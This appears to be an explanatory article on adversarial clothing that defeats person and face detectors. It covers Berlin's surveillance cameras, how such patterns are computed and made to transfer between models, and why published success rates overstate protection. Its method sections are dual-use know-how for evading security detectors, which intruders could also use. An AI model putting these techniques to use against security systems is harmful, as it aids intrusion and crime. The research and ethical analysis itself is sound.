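# Adversarial clothing and the ethics of defeating face and person detectors

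## What street cameras and security detectors do

Adversarial clothing carries an adversarial pattern, a design computed to make a computer-vision model err. Software that detects people in camera images may miss the wearer altogether, though other people just see someone in a loud shirt. Researchers began making such patterns in the 2010s, mostly to learn where the models fail, and artists and fashion labels have since used them to protest against surveillance or to evade it. A burglar could also use them to evade surveillance. Anyone judging one of these garments, or a paper that explains how to make one, therefore needs to know which parts of a camera system it affects and which it doesn't.

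For a long time, a closed-circuit camera fed only a recorder and perhaps a guard who had more screens than they could watch, so there was not much of a system to attack. Newer software can identify faces, follow people from camera to camera and search footage at scale, according to a Guardian passage quoted in The Week's *Adversarial clothing could be the new trend*. These are separate tasks, often done by separate software, and an attack on one need not affect the others.

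### From the lens to the police officer

Suppose a woman walks across a square under a camera that takes 25 pictures, or frames, a second. Each frame first goes through a person detector, software that finds people in an image and draws a box around each without identifying them. Each box has a confidence score, and the system keeps only the boxes that score above a set threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the system miss fewer people but mistake more objects, such as litter bins, for people. A pattern on the woman's clothing can lower her score below the threshold, so the system discards her box even though she is still visible in the frame.

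The operator (whoever runs the cameras and acts on their output) may also want to know who she is. A face detector first finds her face in the frame. Face recognition software then turns the face into a list of numbers and measures how far this list is from the lists for stored faces. A short enough distance counts as a match. On a street, the stored faces usually form a watchlist, for example of people the police want to arrest.

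A tracker joins the detector's boxes from successive frames into a path. In larger systems, it also tries to link a person's path from one camera to the next by face, clothes, build or way of walking. Simple demonstrations of adversarial clothing tend to leave this step out. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) warn in their research review, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, that evading the detector in one frame may achieve little if the system recovers the person's identity over time.

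A camera recording 25 frames per second takes 500 frames of a woman who needs 20 seconds to cross a square. If her shirt has an attack success rate of 90 per cent, meaning that it causes the intended error in nine frames out of ten, the detector still finds her in 50 frames. A tracker can probably bridge the gaps if those frames are scattered through the 20 seconds, but it may lose her if the misses come in one long run. Once the detector has found her, an unusual shirt is also a fairly good cue for finding her again under the next camera.

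Dela Cruz and colleagues also point out that many systems that work at night combine an ordinary camera with a thermal one, which picks up body heat. We can learn little about these systems from a test in ordinary light.

In the last two steps, the system raises an alert, for example when a face matches the watchlist or somebody climbs a fence, and a person in a control room decides how to respond. That person will sometimes catch the software's mistakes, but people tend to trust software's output, a habit psychologists call automation bias, and the human check can fail badly. The Berliner, a city magazine, recounts the case of Alvi Choudhury in Britain, whom police arrested after software wrongly linked him to a burglary. They held him for ten hours, although camera footage proved his alibi.

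### The cameras at Kottbusser Tor

Kottbusser Tor is a roundabout and underground station in Berlin, surrounded by flats, shops and snack bars, where people buy and sell drugs in the open. The police have installed 30 cameras there, at 15 spots according to *So erkennen die neuen KI-Kameras am Kriminalitätshotspot Kottbusser Tor Gewalt* (Siebert, 2026). *Kreisverkehr der Kontrolle* (Schwarzbeck, 2026) dates the start of permanent automated surveillance to 28 October 2026, while Siebert reports that live operation starts in November, with a four-week trial phase.

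Schwarzbeck (2026), in *Was man zum Verhaltensscanner in Berlin wissen sollte*, describes how Berlin's software lays a kind of stick figure over each person, records the figure's pose and movement as numbers, and compares them with its training data. It also uses the whole image to estimate the context. If it calculates a high enough probability that the scene is relevant to the police, a monitor in the control room switches on, and the officer on duty decides whether to ignore the scene or send a patrol. The targets include hitting, kicking and people who have fallen over, as heise online's *Surveillance in Berlin* reports, so an alarm may lead the police to help someone as well as to treat someone as a suspect.

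Mannheim has used similar technology since 2018, with a list of 15 kinds of behaviour for the software to tell apart. The list includes dancing and hugging because the software has to distinguish them from fighting. Schwarzbeck writes that Berlin has no such list and that outsiders do not know which movements set off an alert.

Berlin's police law limits the automated analysis to patterns of behaviour that point to a crime or an accident (Gesetz- und Verordnungsblatt für Berlin, 2025). An alert may not trigger any official measure by itself, and somebody must look at the images or the scene before the police act against a particular person. The law also bans automated remote biometric identification with these cameras, so the system at Kottbusser Tor has no face-recognition step. The police must put up signs, and must normally delete recordings within a month unless they need them to prosecute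 a crime or have grounds to expect a serious one from the person shown. The Greens and the Left have challenged the law in court.

It is very hard for a bystander to tell what the system is doing. The day after the opening ceremony, Schwarzbeck watched a scuffle over a bag of medicines, in which a man shoved a woman who was trying to reach into it. Police officers came out of the nearby station and walked towards the group, but then got into a van and drove away. The cameras may not have covered the spot, the light may have been too poor, or the software or the officer may have rated the scene as harmless. Each explanation puts the miss at a different step, and a bystander cannot tell which is right. Someone who walks past in an adversarial shirt without attracting a patrol likewise learns almost nothing about whether the shirt worked.

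### Weckert's shirt

The artist Simon Weckert made such a shirt in response to the Berlin cameras. In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) describes trying it in front of a camera connected to a large screen. The software drew a green box labeled "PERSON" around Koebler. The box vanished when Koebler held up the shirt, a button-down with blurry blobs of green and pink, and returned when Koebler took it away.

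In Dezeen's *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance*, Weckert says that a detector has learned what people statistically look like in millions of training images, not what a human being is. It relies on visual cues: edges and contrasts, then a head above shoulders, limbs in proportion to a torso, and an unbroken outline. The shirt's pattern disrupts those cues. Weckert used a computer to create it, repeatedly changing a candidate design and measuring how confidently a detector still found the person.

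The detector in question was YOLO, a family of open-source models common in commercial video analysis, and not the police software. Weckert (2026) acknowledges this in *Digital Camouflage*, adding that nobody outside can check how a government system would react and that the work does not promise anonymity. In Berlin, the shirt's effect is also in doubt because it may depend on how the police software fits stick figures to people. Some programs start from a person detector's boxes, so a shirt that removes the box might defeat them too. Others look for joints directly and need no box. Which kind the police use is not public, and Weckert complains that even the manufacturer's name is secret.

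Even a shirt that works perfectly defeats only the software's detection step. Weckert describes the wearer as "present to every human eye, absent to the model". Officers at the monitor or on patrol can still see the wearer, and an investigator can later watch the recording, which shows the wearer as clearly as anyone else. The shirt makes the software less likely to flag the wearer. That could help a good deal in a system where the monitor stays dark until the software raises an alert, but it doesn't make the wearer invisible. It also means the software may fail to detect the wearer collapsing on the pavement.

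A shirt patterned to defeat a person detector leaves the wearer's face uncovered, so a system that looks for faces directly can still find it. Some other garments do target face detectors, and press coverage often confuses the two kinds. *Can fashion beat facial recognition?* (Yaacov, 2026) presents adversarial clothing as a way to disrupt the identification of faces. The Week opens by promising invisibility to face recognition, though it later quotes a warning from Digital Trends that a test on one object detector cannot prove this.

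### Verification, identification and two kinds of error

Face recognition is used for two tasks, which raise different moral questions. Verification is a one-to-one check that a person is who they claim to be, as when a phone checks its owner's face or a door compares a person's face with the photograph on their staff card. Identification is a one-to-many search to find out whose face this is, as when a street camera checks passers-by against a watchlist. Unlike someone at the door, who claims an identity to get in, a person on the street has made no claim and may not know that a search is taking place.

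Errors also add up differently in the two jobs. As a made-up example, suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. At the door, each attempt involves one comparison, so a stranger using a colleague's card gets in by luck once in a million attempts. On the street, with 10,000 faces on the watchlist, each passer-by goes through 10,000 comparisons. The chance of at least one false match is then 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1 per cent. If 50,000 people cross the square in a day, the police get about 500 false alerts. An operator can reduce the alerts by requiring closer matches, but the system will then miss more of the people on the list. Yaacov also mentions studies in which some systems misidentified Black and Asian people more often than white people.

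An attacker may want evasion, where the software fails to detect or recognise them, or impersonation, where it recognises them as a particular other person. Evasion is generally easier because any failure will do, whereas impersonation requires one specific misidentification.

A protester who wants to avoid being recognised by a watchlist camera needs evasion. Evasion is useless at a door controlled by face recognition, because the door stays shut unless the system recognises someone. A thief there needs to impersonate someone with access, who may then get the blame. Impersonation on the street also harms the person the police visit by mistake.

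Many security systems detect people without identifying them. Berlin's police are also buying software to guard public buildings, which according to heise online has to spot people who climb over fences or enter restricted areas. An intruder whom that software misses does not need to impersonate anyone. Intruders and protesters under street cameras therefore both want the same kind of software to miss them, and most of the difficulty in this subject comes from that overlap.

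### Who runs these systems

Police forces are the most visible operators. In Germany, Mannheim and Hamburg used behaviour analysis on their streets before Berlin did. Schwarzbeck writes that systems that compare every face with a list are planned next for railway stations and many city centres. IamExpat's *New German CCTV will use facial recognition and behaviour analysis* reports that the state government of Baden-Württemberg also wants the police to be able to compare the faces with pictures on social media and other websites. British police have gone further with live face recognition. Yaacov reports plans for permanent cameras on Oxford Street in London and deployments at Underground stations.

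Police also use cameras so that they need fewer guards. According to heise online, protecting buildings in Berlin ties up around 400 trained officers, and the police leadership says it cannot keep that up. The tender for software to take over this work allows a false alarm rate of up to 25 per cent. It also lists "loitering or walking around for no reason" among the things to detect, so a system that guards a fence may well also watch the pavement next to it.

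Transport companies have narrower aims, at least to begin with. Berlin's operator, the BVG, had detection cameras at 16 underground stations in July 2026 and expected to reach 23 by the end of the year, according to The Berliner's *BVG Plans to Expand AI Surveillance Cameras*. Until then the cameras had been used to stop vandals in tunnels and on tracks, where hardly anyone has reason to be, but the company now plans to use them in public areas. Bremen's tram operator is starting with passengers, using real-time analysis of images from the nine to eleven cameras in each car, according to heise online's *Algorithms on Patrol*.

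Shops use cameras against theft, and some compare customers' faces with a list of people they have caught stealing before, which is identification by a private company. Banks mostly use verification, when a customer opens an account by phone or an employee enters a secure area. They also have alarms that only need to detect a person in the vault at night.

### Four judgements

Weckert's shirt raises four separate questions. The first is whether it works, which depends on the step it attacks and the system it faces. A box vanishing on an artist's screen is evidence about YOLO, but only weak evidence about detection at Kottbusser Tor. The second is whether wearing the shirt is acceptable, since it can be a fair protest even if it fools nothing, and wrong to wear past a particular detector even if it works perfectly. The third is whether researchers should publish the tools for making such patterns.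 Weckert trained his with openly released software, which intruders can use too. The fourth is whether engineers and their employers should help an operator harden a detector, which means changing it so that such attacks fail more often, when the improved detector may be used over a bank vault or a demonstration.

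## How a printed pattern can hide a person from a detector

A detector discards any box that scores below its threshold, so Weckert's shirt made the box around Koebler vanish by lowering scores. A classifier, the simpler kind of vision software, gives a whole image one label, such as "stop sign", so an attacker has only one answer to change. Detectors are harder to design against because they locate objects by scoring candidate boxes of different shapes and sizes all over the image, which leaves many scores to lower.

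YOLOv2, an older version of YOLO and the most common target in this research, divides an image into a grid and predicts five boxes for each cell. An image of 640 by 640 pixels has 20 by 20 cells, which makes 2,000 boxes. For each box, the software estimates how likely it is to contain an object (the objectness score) and what kind of object that would be (the class score).

Many of these boxes overlap the same person. The software normally keeps the one with the highest score and drops the rest, so that each person has a single box. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019) points out that if a pattern lowers the score of only the best box, the software keeps the next best. So the pattern has to push the score of every box on the wearer below the threshold at the same time.

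### How a computer finds the pattern

Wu's co-author Tom Goldstein, of the University of Maryland, wrote on Reddit as tomgoldsteincs that the team also tried designing patterns by hand, but the computed ones were far more powerful.

A detector is trained on example images by adjusting millions of internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs are correct. To make an adversarial pattern, a designer keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pattern's colours until the detector makes mistakes. *Invisibility cloak* (2019), a University of Maryland project page, outlines the procedure. The computer runs the detector on photographs, draws the pattern over each person it finds, and calculates which small colour changes would lower the detection scores. It then makes those changes and repeats the process.

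In simplified form, the designer is trying to solve this problem:

minₚ Eₓ,ₜ [ maxᵢ sᵢ( t(x, p) ) ]

The pattern is p, and x is a picture of a person. A random change in the angle, light, distance and folds in the fabric is t, so t(x, p) is a picture of that person wearing the pattern under those conditions. The detector gives each candidate box i a person score sᵢ, and maxᵢ takes the highest of these scores, because if it is below the threshold, all the others are too. E is the expected value, or average, over all the pictures and conditions, and minₚ means finding the pattern that makes this average as low as possible.

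*Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, by Xu, Zhang and colleagues, uses an objective of this kind and adds a penalty for abrupt colour changes between neighbouring dots. Wu and colleagues penalise every box that scores near or above the threshold, not just the highest-scoring one. Both methods avoid wasting computation on boxes that the detector would discard anyway.

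How well a pattern hides a person depends on which score it is designed to lower. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) tried several versions in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*. When they lowered the class score, the detector tended to switch from "person" to another class, and one of their patterns came to look like a teddy bear to both people and the detector. Lowering only objectness worked much better. The detector still found 26 per cent of people in their test images, compared with 78 per cent when the pattern was designed to lower only the class score. *VFACamou* (2026), which deals with cameras on drones, adds that an accurately placed box can reveal a person even if the detector is no longer confident that the box contains one.

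The averaging, which researchers call expectation over transformation, lets a printed pattern work in the street. A pattern computed for a single photograph can depend on accidental details of that photograph, and may stop working when the wearer steps sideways or the light changes. Averaging over many conditions favours patterns that keep working through such changes, though they are weaker in any one view than a pattern made for that view alone.

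Printed patterns still do worse in reality than in simulation. To find out why, Wu and colleagues made paper dolls by printing photographs of people and dressing them in paper patterns, then photographed the result. The dolls did only slightly better than full-size posters, so the team attributed most of the loss to the camera, which breaks the image into pixels, processes it and compresses it.

### Why cloth is harder than cardboard

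A sheet of cardboard stays flat, so a few numbers can describe each change in how it looks as it tilts, moves farther away or falls into shadow. But a shirt creases differently at every step, and one part of the pattern may stretch while another disappears into a fold. When Xu and colleagues printed the Leuven cardboard pattern on a T-shirt, it hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in only 18 per cent of video frames.

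They dealt with this by filming people moving in a shirt with a checkerboard print. The corners of the squares showed how each part of the cloth shifted from frame to frame, and the team added similar distortions to the random changes in t. In simulation, the success rate against YOLOv2 rose from 48 to 74 per cent.

Wu and colleagues also simulated folds, but found that this made their pattern worse. They attribute this to the optimisation, which becomes harder as the simulated changes become more complicated. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because Xu's team took its folds from film of a real shirt, while Wu's team crumpled the pattern at random. Treating cloth as flat is a mistake, but simulated folds may help only if they resemble those of a real shirt.

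### Why the head and legs vanish too

A patterned sweater can hide the whole person from a detector, even though it leaves the head and legs uncovered. The detector can usually find someone who is partly hidden, such as a person standing behind a tree with only their arms and legs showing. Goldstein reports a test in which a white poster was held over the sweater. The detector then found Goldstein's head and legs, but without the poster it usually found nothing.

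The pattern can affect detection beyond the torso it covers. A detector scores each box using features, which are numbers that summarise part of the image, and the features for a box around the legs also take in a wide surrounding area. Goldstein calls this a "wide field of view". A pattern within that area distorts the features, so the box scores low even though nothing covers the legs. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), a research survey, describes a more extreme pattern, which a designer can place anywhere in an image, without overlapping the objects, to make the detector miss all of them. The Maryland pattern also makes the detector miss chairs and, often, the horse under a rider.

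This explains how the effect spreads, but not why a particular arrangement of colours causes it. Weckert's explanation, that the pattern breaks up edges and outlines, is plausible but incomplete. Goldstein says nobody understands why the patterns work.

Researchers at least know that not just any loud print will work. Wu and colleagues compared their YOLOv2 pattern with a plain grey patch and with a piece of a Georges Seurat painting that looks rather like it. YOLOv2's average precision, a 0-to-100 measure of detection quality, was 64 with no patch. It fell to 48 with the grey patch, 43 with the Seurat and 11 with the computed pattern. A printed poster of the pattern also worked poorly when they held it upside down.

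### From make-up to whole outfits

Artists tried to defeat cameras before researchers computed patterns to do so. Williams's *The evolving aesthetics of privacy* describes how Adam Harvey worked with make-up artists in 2011 on CV Dazzle, a set of hairstyles and make-up designs that changed the light and dark areas of a face that detection software relies on. Much of Harvey's work targets OpenCV, a free software library. Face detectors of that era looked for fixed contrasts, such as eyes darker than the cheeks below them, so a designer could work out what to paint, which nobody can do for a network with millions of weights. Goldstein doubts that anyone has ever demonstrated that CV Dazzle works.

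In 2016, Sharif and colleagues used a computer to design a pattern that fooled face recognition when printed on spectacle frames. According to Thys and colleagues, later designers kept two features of their method. It computed the pattern over a large set of images instead of one, and it penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

Researchers then turned to detectors, first attacking the detection of stop signs, which all look alike. People differ in size, clothes, skin colour and pose, and they turn their backs. To handle this variety, Thys and colleagues computed their pattern using photographs of many different people. The result was a cardboard square, about 40 centimetres across, that hid the person holding it from YOLOv2. It worked best in the middle of the body, where the computer had always placed it in the photographs, but a guard could fairly easily spot someone holding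 it there.

With the T-shirt designed by Xu and colleagues, the wearer did not have to hold the pattern. Wu and colleagues used a sweater to study how well a pattern made for one detector worked on others. Both designs still needed the wearer to face the camera or, with the sweater, to face away from it. The T-shirt's success rate fell sharply once the wearer turned 30 degrees, and Goldstein says the team did not design the sweater to work from the side.

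A camera viewing a person from the side sees only part of a pattern printed on the chest, and that part may not fool the detector. Repeating the pattern across the fabric helps only partly, because the camera may see pieces of several copies but no complete one. In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022), Hu, Huang and colleagues therefore computed a texture from which any piece works by itself, wherever it is cut. A tailor can make it into a T-shirt, skirt or dress regardless of where the pattern falls.

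### The designs of 2025 and 2026

Most of these designs treated each frame separately. But a tracker can keep following a person through scattered missed detections, as it did with the woman crossing the square, so a design that fails in a few frames may fail altogether. In *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025) compute patterns for a shirt, trousers and a hat over whole walking sequences. They simulate how the cloth moves on a walking body and give most weight to the frames in which the detector is most confident.

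In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) reward a pattern for making a detector miss its wearer in many consecutive frames, as seen from cameras mounted high above the street. In their simulations, the pattern badly disrupted trackers that depend on a detector's boxes but barely affected one that follows a person by matching their appearance, without using a detector.

Other designs target cameras that sense heat. *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a T-shirt that looks plain black until the wearer switches on a heating element. The heat turns the black dye clear, revealing a pattern for ordinary cameras, while the heated areas form a second pattern for infrared cameras. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) also describes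 clothing aimed at detectors that combine visible and infrared images.

The on-off switch may matter more than the infrared. Dela Cruz and colleagues observe that a system can seem reliable when someone only watches it run, then fail when a wearer activates such a garment. The switch also removes the main social drawback of adversarial clothing, having to wear it all day. Long and colleagues present the shirt as a way to protect privacy, although several of them work at the Chinese Academy of Military Science.

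*AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes a pattern meant to pass for ordinary camouflage. The pattern is made of small tiles, and a computer chooses each tile's design and position. If a fold hides some tiles, the others still work.

Wang and colleagues compared the new tiles with older designs in simulations against YOLOv5. As a single patch, the Leuven pattern scored about 13 per cent, no better than random camouflage, but it reached 62 per cent when repeated over the whole outfit. The 2022 texture rose from 39 to 97 per cent in the same way, almost matching the tiles at 97.5. Much of the apparent progress since 2019 thus seems to come from covering more of the body, and the tiles' main advantage over the texture may be that they look less odd.

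In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) use a computer to choose the colours, width and angle of simple stripes or chevrons that people can paint on their own faces. Earlier computed make-up often needed a separate design for each wearer, but everybody can use this same pattern. It is designed to defeat face recognition, so a person detector would still draw a box around the wearer.

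### White boxes, black boxes and transfer

The explanation so far assumes that the designer has the detector on their own computer. Researchers call this a white-box attack. The attacker knows the model's structure and weights, and can calculate how each dot of colour affects each score. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge.

An attacker who cannot see a detector's inner workings can use trial and error. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes a method that varies the texture, size and position of a pattern and improves it using only the detector's scores, within a fixed number of tries. The attacker needs access to those scores, which a police control room does not provide.

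A person in the street therefore depends on transfer. The designer computes the pattern against a model they have, called a surrogate, and hopes that the unknown detector will make the same mistake. This has become a mainstream approach, according to *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025). *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) states the usual assumption that the designer knows everything about one detector and expects the pattern to work on others they know nothing about.

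A pattern made for one detector may also work against others in the same family. These detectors share much of their structure, and developers often train them on the same public images, so they probably share weaknesses too. Huang and colleagues found that a pattern made for YOLOv5 succeeded 87 per cent of the time against YOLOv2. Retraining a detector on different images does not help its operator much. Goldstein calls transfer between training sets reliable, and the Maryland pattern for YOLOv2 worked at least as well on a copy that the team had retrained from scratch.

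The evidence conflicts on whether patterns transfer between families of detectors. The usual test is to try a pattern made for YOLO on Faster R-CNN, which first picks out regions that might contain something and then classifies them. Thys and colleagues found that their pattern did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN. Xu and colleagues measured transfer between the two at 10 to 13 per cent. Wu and colleagues found in simulation that YOLO patterns transferred well to Faster R-CNN but not the other way round, while Goldstein said the opposite on Reddit. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports strong transfer in both directions.

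Huang and colleagues report transfer rates of 4 to 30 per cent for YOLO patterns against Faster R-CNN. But another of their tests gives 77 to 80 per cent for a pattern also made with YOLOv2, at all but the strictest setting for what counts as a correct box. Both results are unlikely to be right unless the outcome depends heavily on the test method. A transfer rate describes a particular pattern, pair of models and test, and is a poor guide to other combinations.

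A pattern that hides people from one version of YOLO may not work against another. Goldstein says that sweaters that beat YOLOv2 also beat YOLOv3 but fail against a fairly similar small version of YOLO. Huang and colleagues tried the Leuven, T-shirt and 2022 patterns, all made for YOLOv2, on three newer versions released between 2023 and 2025. All three still found at least 92 per cent of the wearers. Two of them found only about two thirds of the people wearing Huang's own pattern, but the newest, YOLOv12, again found 92 per cent. Wang and colleagues had more success by designing their pattern on a newer version, YOLOv8. It worked 63 per cent of the time against YOLO26, a 2026 model.

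The effect also varies between face recognition models. Borsukiewicz and colleagues computed chevrons against one model, FaceNet. In simulation, the best of these cut FaceNet's accuracy to below 1 per cent, while three other models kept accuracies between 36 and 58 per cent.

Designers can improve their chances of success by optimizing a pattern against several models at once. Xu and colleagues did this with YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN. When they simply averaged the two models, the pattern's success rate was 60 per cent against YOLOv2 and 32 per cent against Faster R-CNN. Giving more weight to whichever model was harder to fool made the rates more even, at 53 and 47 per cent. Such a pattern may also work on a model outside the group. Goldstein's laboratory computed changes to images that fooled several face recognition models, and the same changes also fooled Amazon's commercial service.

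This uncertainty is worse for some attackers than others. A protester at Kottbusser Tor cannot find out who made the police software, let alone test a shirt against it. An employee with access to their company's detector may be able to treat it as a white box.

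## Judging whether the clothing works on real cameras

A protester who cannot test a shirt against the police's software has to rely on someone else's test, usually reported as a single percentage in a news story or on a shop's website. If she trusts that figure too much, she may go to a demonstration without the mask she would otherwise have worn, and the police may arrest her afterwards. Most published percentages are probably accurate, but they measure something narrower than what she needs to know, which is whether the cameras will pick her out at any point during the demonstration.

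### What a success rate counts

The T-shirt made by Xu and colleagues is a good one to practise on, because they described their 2020 test in detail. It evaded YOLOv2 in 74 per cent of frames in simulation but only 57 per cent on real people. The second figure is an average over 24 short phone videos, and the rate was 64 per cent indoors but 47 per cent outdoors. In a separate test with the wearer sitting down, it was 32 per cent. The shirt worked well only within about 4 metres of the camera, and street cameras are seldom that close to people. These figures are out of date in any case, since newer versions of YOLO detect nearly everyone who wears the pattern.

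Quartz reported that a shirt like the one Xu and colleagues tested "will fail roughly 43% of the time". That figure is the share of video frames in which YOLOv2 detected the wearer, though most people would take it to mean that 57 walks out of 100 go unnoticed. The average test video had about 39 frames, so YOLOv2 detected the wearer in about 17 frames per video. A buyer cannot tell from the 57 per cent success rate in how many videos, if any, the wearer went undetected from start to finish.

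The results also depend on what the testers count as a miss. Xu and colleagues ignored any box with a confidence score below 0.7. That was fair, because YOLOv2 still found over 97 per cent of people in normal clothes at this threshold, but an operator who sets a lower one will catch more wearers. Zhou and colleagues, who designed a matching shirt, trousers and hat, set theirs at 0.3, which makes detection harder to evade, so the headline figures are not a fair way to rank the two designs.

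Testers also have to decide how closely a box must fit the wearer to count as a detection. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025), the attack succeeds in a frame if no "person" box has an overlap above 0.5 with the box around the real person. Overlap here means the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. A box around just the wearer's head and shoulders therefore counts as a success for the clothes, although a guard would see a box marked "person" on the screen. Zhou and colleagues tried several overlap thresholds in simulation. The same clothes succeeded in about 87 per cent of frames when almost any overlap counted as a detection and in 96 per cent when the overlap had to reach 0.5, so the stricter definition removed more than two thirds of the failures.

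A test should also show how often a different loud shirt would have hidden the wearer. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) provides a good example of this comparison. Volunteers wore clothing designed to hide them from YOLOv9 on a thermal camera, and it did so in 80 per cent of images indoors and 77 per cent outdoors. The detector missed people in ordinary clothes 7 or 8 per cent of the time, and people in clothes with a random pattern 27 per cent of the time indoors and 23 per cent outdoors. The computed design therefore added about 54 percentage points over the random pattern, which is still a large effect. Without such a comparison, though, someone selling clothes with a random pattern could truthfully advertise a success rate of about a quarter.

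### Simulated people and real ones

The strongest recent figures for an ordinary camera are for a camouflage made of small tiles, which Wang and colleagues published in August 2026. When real people wore it, the detector missed them more than 90 per cent of the time at most angles around a full circle. The detector almost never missed people in ordinary camouflage. This is a big advance on the T-shirt, which stopped working when the wearer turned.

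The main text breaks down the real-world results by angle only, and its figures for distance come from simulation. In simulation, the success rate fell from 96 per cent at 3 metres to 61 per cent at 9 metres. The rate for random camouflage rose from 17 to 32 per cent, presumably because people who appear smaller are harder to detect whatever they wear. The computed pattern's advantage thus shrank from 79 points to 29 over six metres, a distance much shorter than the width of Kottbusser Tor.

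Simulation can also be badly wrong about real people. In March 2026, Borsukiewicz and colleagues in Luxembourg reported painting their computed stripes and chevrons on the faces of 20 people. They took 1,120 photographs, with the head in five positions and at two distances, and tested ten face recognition models on whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Without paint, the models were right 99.5 per cent of the time on average. That fell to 95 per cent with a random pattern and 80 per cent with the best computed pattern.

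Before the painting, the team had used an image generator to make realistic pictures of faces with the same pattern. Average accuracy on those pictures was 26 per cent, which means recognition failed about three times in four. On real faces it failed one time in five. For one of the models, IResNet18, accuracy was 17 per cent on the generated pictures and 97 per cent on the real faces. Someone who chose this pattern because of the simulation would have spent ten minutes painting their face and got almost no protection against that model.

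The photographs were sharp, evenly lit and taken on the same day, which makes recognition easier than it is on a street, so the paint may work better there than it did in this test. The simulation ranked the three patterns in the right order, so it seems decent for choosing between designs, though poor for deciding whether to rely on one.

### Ninety per cent of the frames

Several of the painted volunteers said that their phones would no longer unlock. This is a real effect on a commercial product, but it is weak evidence about police cameras, because phone makers have good reason to set a strict threshold for a match. Letting a stranger in is worse than making the owner type a code. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest that their paint might also work better against searches of enormous databases, where many stored faces look alike. That may be true for a single photograph, but a street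 camera takes many, and any of them could produce a match.

Lujo Bauer, a security researcher who worked on the adversarial spectacle frames of 2016, considers an attack that fools the software in 90 per cent of video frames. On a lecture slide in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Bauer gives it a 100 per cent chance of defeating face login on a laptop and a 0 per cent chance of keeping someone unrecognised at a political protest. Bauer calls this "unhappy speculation", but simple arithmetic mostly supports it.

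Suppose that the software misses the protester in 90 per cent of frames, and that each frame is independent of the others. The chance that it misses her in all of n frames is 0.9ⁿ. For 30 frames, just over a second of video at 25 frames a second, that is about 4 per cent. For 100 frames, or four seconds, it is about 0.003 per cent. If she takes 500 frames to cross the square, she would need a shirt that works in 99.86 per cent of frames to have an even chance of crossing undetected.

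An attacker at a login screen needs only one success, unlike the protester, whom a single failure may expose. If the attacker gets three tries, each with a 90 per cent chance of success, the probability that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. The chance of at least one success is therefore 99.9 per cent.

In real footage, though, results are correlated from frame to frame. Two frames taken a twenty-fifth of a second apart show the same folds, the same light and nearly the same pose, so if the shirt works in one it will probably work in the next. In an extreme case, the shirt might work for the whole crossing on nine days out of ten and fail for the whole crossing on the tenth. It would still succeed in 90 per cent of frames, but the woman's chance of crossing unseen would now be 90 per cent as well. The attacker does worse than with independent tries, because three tries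 that all succeed or fail together are no better than one.

Zhou and colleagues measured how strong this effect is for their clothes. They filmed wearers in clips of about 180 frames, or three seconds. The detector missed the wearer in 86.2 per cent of frames on average. If misses had been independent from frame to frame, the detector would have missed the wearer in every frame of about one clip in 400 billion, but it did so in 39.6 per cent of clips.

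So Bauer's zero is too pessimistic for a three-second glimpse, but it looks more accurate for a walk across a square. In the clips where the detector found the wearer, it did so in about 23 per cent of frames, or some 40 frames per clip. A 20-second walk is as long as nearly seven such clips. If the clips were independent, which is again too pessimistic an assumption, the chance of going undetected through all seven would be about 0.15 per cent.

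Correlation also means that failures last. Bauer reports that with the spectacle frames, each degree the wearer's head turned sideways multiplied the success rate by 0.94, so turning 20 degrees would cut it to less than a third. A protester who turns to talk to a friend is easier to recognise for the whole conversation, which could last several hundred video frames.

All of this assumes that one good frame is enough for the operator. That is roughly right for a face camera with a watchlist, since one clear match can trigger an alert. Software that analyses behaviour has to track a movement over time, and may ignore anyone it detects only now and then. Suppose it ignores people until it has detected them in five consecutive frames. If frames are independent, the shirt that works 90 per cent of the time would then expose its wearer on only about one crossing in 200, although it is almost useless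 when one frame is enough. If failures come in long runs, five in a row is much less rare, and the shirt does worse. Outsiders rarely know which rule an operator uses.

Trackers can bridge gaps between detections, which makes evasion even harder for the wearer. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019), which deals with self-driving cars that track other vehicles, considers a tracker that keeps a lost object's track for 60 frames, or two seconds, before deleting it. An attack that only hides the object from the detector must work in 60 consecutive frames to be sure of defeating this tracker. The paper translates this into a success rate of over 98.3 per cent, or 59 frames out of 60. If the frames are independent, even that rate is too low, because an attack with exactly that rate would work throughout a given run of 60 frames only 36 per cent of the time. A shirt that works in 90 per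 cent of frames would do so about twice in a thousand tries.

### What a test of a surveillance system needs

Dela Cruz and colleagues turn this kind of worry into a list of demands. They want tests to use something that a person might plausibly wear, and they arrange the tests in five stages:

1. Digital tests of a single model, frame by frame.
2. Laboratory tests with a printed or wearable pattern at short range.
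3. Tests at other distances and with other cameras, which process images differently.
4. Tests over time, including whether a tracker keeps the right identity attached to the right person.
5. Tests with visible and thermal cameras together, and with clothing that the wearer can switch on.

They write that most papers cover the early stages and far fewer cover all five. The T-shirt test reached the second stage and part of the third, since Xu and colleagues varied the distance and, in some tests, used two iPhone models. The thermal clothing test went a little further with distance, and the clothing's success dropped quickly beyond 8 metres.

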